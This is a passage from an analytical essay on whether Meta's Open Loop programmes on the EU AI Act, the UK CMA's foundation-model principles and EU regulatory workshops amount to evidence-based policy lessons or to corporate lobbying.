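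Open Loop had access to people writing the law. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, opened the programme's kickoff event, and Eva Maydell, who handled the Act for another committee, was an observer. The programme may therefore have strengthened the case for some amendments. But Open Loop does not identify any provision that lawmakers changed because of its findings, and the earlier proposals are enough to explain the closest matches.

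### Later evidence on whether companies can comply

As of December 2026, the articles that the companies discussed are still not in force for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet compare the companies' predictions with their experience of complying. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running.

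The reasons for the delay still support one of Open Loop's findings. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and guidance were late and many national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The companies had asked for this kind of help in 2022. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to provide a simplified documentation form for small and mid-sized companies, similar to the templates participants wanted. This confirmation comes from the institutions that wrote the Act, though it is not fully independent because lawmakers drew partly on consultations with stakeholders.

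The same regulation introduced fines for companies that fail to share information along the value chain, the series of firms that supply the data, models and tools for a finished system. Participants who could not describe another company's pre-trained model would benefit from that stricter rule, which makes it harder to read the companies' complaints as a case for fewer duties.

Independent research on sandboxes only partly agrees with Open Loop. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three challenges for member states: building capacity, coordinating authorities and making sandboxes attractive to providers. Andrade and Zarra also expected capacity to be a problem, since a regulator can admit only a limited number of companies, but their participants were so enthusiastic that attracting providers hardly looked difficult. Ahern's concern about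 attracting providers is the more realistic starting point for a regulator, because companies that apply have to commit staff and reveal their problems to an authority, while participants in the forum did not have to do either.

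## Whether the reports are lessons or lobbying

In the AI Act programme, companies at least worked through the wording of a law. Open Loop's 2024 British programme and 2025 European workshops were closer to ordinary advocacy. Their main recommendations rest on participants' opinions, and several resemble what Meta was asking governments to do.

### The British programme on competition

The CMA's principles are about foundation models, large AI systems that other companies adapt to their own purposes. The final version of April 2024 has six headings: access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Many of the principles concern the conduct of powerful companies. For example, early leaders should not gain an entrenched advantage, and "powerful partnerships" should not make it harder for others to compete. The principles applied to Meta, the test's sponsor, because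 it had developed the Llama family of foundation models.

Open Loop tested the text only by asking participants about it. The 14 organisations filled in a 20-question survey on the clarity, feasibility and likely effect of the principles. Researchers then interviewed each organisation for an hour, and participants met experts and CMA officials at a round table in London. The report's statement that fewer than half knew the principles does not quite match its survey, in which 43% were "somewhat familiar" with them, 21% had a general familiarity, and 36% knew little or nothing about them.

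Some of the results are useful to the CMA. Participants had trouble telling "diversity" from "choice", which the CMA could fix by renaming one of them. Only two organisations (14%) thought they could act on the access principle, but that principle is largely about whether powerful companies leave data, computing power and expertise available to others. Most participants used other companies' models, adapted them or built applications on them, so they could do little to comply with it. Participants were also unsure whom the principle addressed.

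Open Loop recommends that the CMA encourage the use of open-source models and that future laws support them. Participants rated open models above closed ones for transparency and accountability (4.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale) and ease of development (4.1 to 3.6). They saw almost no difference in security and privacy, and thought open models slightly harder to staff and integrate. Only 7%, a single organisation, had experience with fully open models, though that figure may understate their experience with models like Llama because the survey had a separate category for downloadable models. The ratings are impressions, and they don't show that a policy favouring open source would increase competition.

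Meta also gains more from the recommendation the more loosely a regulator defines "open source". Bąk (2024), in *Unmasking Big Tech's AI Policy Playbook*, argues that Llama does not deserve the label, because Meta withholds the training data and restricts who may use the models, and suspects that the label could win Meta the lighter rules that lawmakers intend for genuine open-source projects. Open Loop's participants disagreed about the term too, and some reserved "fully open" for models whose weights, code and data are all public. However, the CMA had already said in its principles that open-source models can lower barriers to entry, so Open Loop did not invent that argument.

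The recommendation to speed up reviews of partnerships has the least support. Participants wanted to know what kinds of deals would worry the CMA, which is a good reason to publish guidance. Open Loop's only argument for faster reviews is that AI products and markets change quickly. It gives no example of a slow review and doesn't say how many participants complained about one. Meta discloses lobbying on competition in the United States, and a large company has an obvious interest in getting its deals approved quickly. A startup that needs a large partner could also benefit, but Open Loop does not discuss what the CMA might miss if it had less time.

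Participants also wanted enforcement, which Open Loop did not recommend. The body of the report describes "strong sentiment" that companies would need it as well as more specific guidance, especially on transparency and interoperability. Many also worried that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. In the corresponding recommendation, Open Loop asks the CMA only for "flexible, iterative guidance" and an explanation of how it will use its powers. The summary of findings presents the participants' wish for enforcement as uncertainty about whether the CMA intends to enforce the principles at all.

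### The European workshops

The workshops had no rule to test, so participants described their experiences, grouped the problems and suggested solutions. Open Loop arranged the results as a "Regulatory Iceberg" with three layers: conflicting laws, institutions that don't coordinate, and a regulatory culture that inhibits innovation. Open Loop considers the Digital Omnibus insufficient and wants the EU to replace "zero-risk" enforcement with a culture of learning.

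A lawyer can check the claim about conflicting laws by comparing the AI Act with the GDPR, but the claim about culture is much harder to check. Open Loop's summary cites no case in which an authority demanded zero risk and does not say how many of the more than 120 participants thought this was a problem. The Chatham House rule probably made people more candid, but it also keeps readers from learning whether a complaint came from a company in a dispute with a regulator.

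Meta was making similar arguments in its own name. In a submission on the Digital Omnibus dated 14 October 2025, shortly after the last workshops, Meta (2025) complained about the growing number of digital regulators and complex laws. In its response to a broader review of EU digital law, the Digital Fitness Check, Meta (2026) blamed a "regulate-first, risk-averse mindset" and called for a "paradigm shift", a phrase Open Loop had also used. Meta wanted an overhaul of enforcement, a binding duty on digital regulators to promote innovation and growth, and a halt to new digital legislation. Open Loop's summary does not go as far as the last two demands. The executive summary of Meta's response names eleven outside sources of evidence, none of them Open Loop.

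The workshops discussed the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, privacy laws that affect Meta's main business. Meta complains that they limit the marketing analytics it can offer to businesses. It also says that regulatory uncertainty delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, and that objections from the privacy group NOYB and the Irish regulator delayed the training of its AI on users' public data. Participants may well have shared these frustrations. Meta points to a letter in which 20 member states asked for a review of excessive EU rules, so the complaint is common outside the company. But its popularity does not show that enforcement is too strict. Showing that would require comparing the products that enforcement delayed with the harm it prevented.

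*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a more independent account of how regulators learn, describes a cycle in which the AI Act puts pressure on companies, companies change their practices, and officials use the resulting evidence to revise standards and laws. The paper argues that this requires some legal uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, because people have to work out together what an abstract requirement means in practice. Enforcement supplies part of the pressure in this model, so a regulator that stopped enforcing would probably learn less. Open Loop's contrast between enforcement and learning is therefore too simple, although the greater cooperation it seeks between companies and regulators fits the model well.

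### Who makes the choices

Meta designed the British programme, and its director of public policy for Northern Europe, Chris Yiu, wrote a foreword. Yiu urges the CMA to fulfil its mandate by "accelerating growth" and hopes to reduce conflicts between competition principles and other rules, especially data protection law. For the AI Act, Meta shared the design with its government partners, but its own staff wrote the report. So Meta had a say at every stage, from the choice of rule to the final recommendations.

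The choice of participants also influences the results. The CMA's principles are supposed to protect consumers, but no consumer organisation was represented among the British programme's outside experts, who included people from the Startup Coalition, the trade body techUK and OpenUK, which promotes open-source technology. No job applicants took part when companies discussed hiring systems in the AI Act forum. Companies know most about the cost of complying with a rule, but the people whom a system rejects or misidentifies know more about the harm that the rule could prevent. An applicant might be less troubled by long technical documentation if it helped to prove discrimination.

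The talks and advertising credits that Meta offered in the AI Act programme were probably too small to change anyone's opinion of Article 10. They may have affected who joined, though, because credits on Meta's platforms are most useful to companies that want to advertise there. A company that hopes to work with Meta also has a reason to be polite in front of Meta's staff.

Outsiders can check little of the analysis, because Open Loop published averages, percentages and a description of its method for the British programme, but not the individual answers or the interviews. The method section also has some errors. It includes a passage about workshops on red-teaming and synthetic content, apparently left over from the American programme, and it describes two expert workshops, while the main text mentions three meetings. These errors don't discredit the findings, but they give readers more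 reason to want the unpublished records.

### Evidence that the reports are more than advocacy

Open Loop discloses who runs it, and it let outsiders watch. Observers of the AI Act programme included officials from the OECD and from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Academics from Oxford, Leiden and Bologna also took part, as did Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger safeguards on AI. Andrade and Zarra thank them but do not say they endorsed the recommendations. In Britain, the outside experts commented on the draft findings and recommendations, and Open Loop says it used their feedback.

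The reports also state some limits. The British one warns that participants may have described their practices too favourably, that 14 organisations cannot represent the whole industry, and that the answers come from only two months. It does not list Meta's interest in the outcome as a possible source of bias. Andrade and Zarra call their recommendations tentative.

Some findings don't obviously help Meta. Andrade and Zarra recommend that authorities have enough qualified staff to assess companies' technical documentation. Large companies may also prefer competent regulators, because their decisions are easier to predict, but the recommendation would still make it harder to get away with poor documentation. The British report includes the participants' wish for enforcement and the 7% figure on open models, both of which a lobbyist could have left out.

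### Defenders and critics

Few outsiders have written about Open Loop by name, and those who have are mostly favourable. Fuelle (2023), in *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the AI Act programme "trailblazing", but Fuelle works for Credo AI, one of the participating companies, and spoke at the programme's opening event. The Privacy + Security Academy put Open Loop's reports on the reading list for a panel of "pioneers" in testing regulation, and one of the three speakers came from Meta. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues are better placed to judge, since they work at a public research institute and a university in Luxembourg, but they only cite the AI Act report as an example of policy prototyping with actionable recommendations.

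Published criticism that names Open Loop is hard to find. The closest is general criticism of large technology companies' arguments and methods. Bąk warns that when their lobbyists ask for "workable regulation", they mean rules that are late, light or voluntary. Open Loop's aim of making rules "clear, implementable and effective" sounds similar. The warning is a reason to examine each proposal, but it cannot settle whether a particular rule is unworkable. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* argues more broadly that company research depends too much on profit to serve the public interest reliably. It also treats the Digital Omnibus as deregulation, whereas Open Loop thinks the package does not go far enough.

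### Lobbying and regulatory capture

EU rules define lobbying broadly. The 2021 agreement on the EU's mandatory Transparency Register covers activities that aim to influence EU policy or legislation, and lists commissioning and carrying out research among its examples. The quality of the research makes no difference, so a report can be lobbying in the legal sense and still teach lawmakers something true. Facebook introduced Open Loop as an extension of its work on policy recommendations, so the AI Act programme and the workshops would probably count. The British programme would not, because the register covers only the EU's institutions.

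Regulatory capture is a much more serious charge. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. They consider some industry participation desirable because regulators need technical expertise. Nobody has shown that Open Loop led to capture in this sense, because there is no good evidence that it changed any law, let alone for the worse.

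The same research does help explain how a programme like Open Loop could have influence without changing a specific clause. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy, mainly in the United States, in early 2024. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence policy. In nine, they named "information management", which includes withholding some information and publicising favourable examples. One expert described companies that host workshops to frame which harms of AI policymakers should worry about. Open Loop's European workshops took a similar form but framed the harms of regulation instead.

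*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including organising small companies to oppose a policy and using studies that lack scientific rigour. They found the argument that rules are "red tape" in 15 of 100 news articles on AI regulation. Their categories are useful for noticing patterns, but not for deciding whether a complaint is justified. They count the objection that regulators' demands are "unrealistic" among the narratives that support capture, yet the draft AI Act's requirement for error-free data was unrealistic. Classifying the articles also required a lot of judgement, since the two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

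### How a sound finding can serve the sponsor

Meta's March 2023 announcement of the AI Act results shows how accurate findings can give a one-sided impression. When Andrade and Zarra condensed their recommendations for the announcement, they kept the objection to requiring error-free data and the request for simpler documentation, but dropped the call for enough qualified staff to check that documentation. A lawmaker who read only the announcement would learn that companies found the paperwork unclear, but not that regulators might lack the staff to check it.

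In the announcement, Andrade and Zarra also wrote that "European businesses identified" the recommendations, which the two had formulated themselves in the report. A demand from dozens of small European companies carries more political weight than one from two Meta employees. The participants did supply much of the evidence, but Meta's staff decided what to ask and which answers to turn into recommendations. The report had also concluded only tentatively that highly prescriptive rules might be harder to follow, while the announcement said participants had warned against "too-detailed rules".

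None of this makes the objection to requiring error-free data wrong, because anyone can check the reasoning without trusting Meta. The sponsor's influence matters more for questions that need a fair sample or a balanced list of topics, such as which problems are most urgent or whether the rules as a whole are too strict. If a company asks developers only about a law's burdens, the answers together will favour reducing those burdens, even though each answer may be true. Readers can partly correct for this by checking the body of a report for requests left out of its recommendations, such as the British participants' wish for enforcement, but they can't tell how participants would have answered questions that were never asked.
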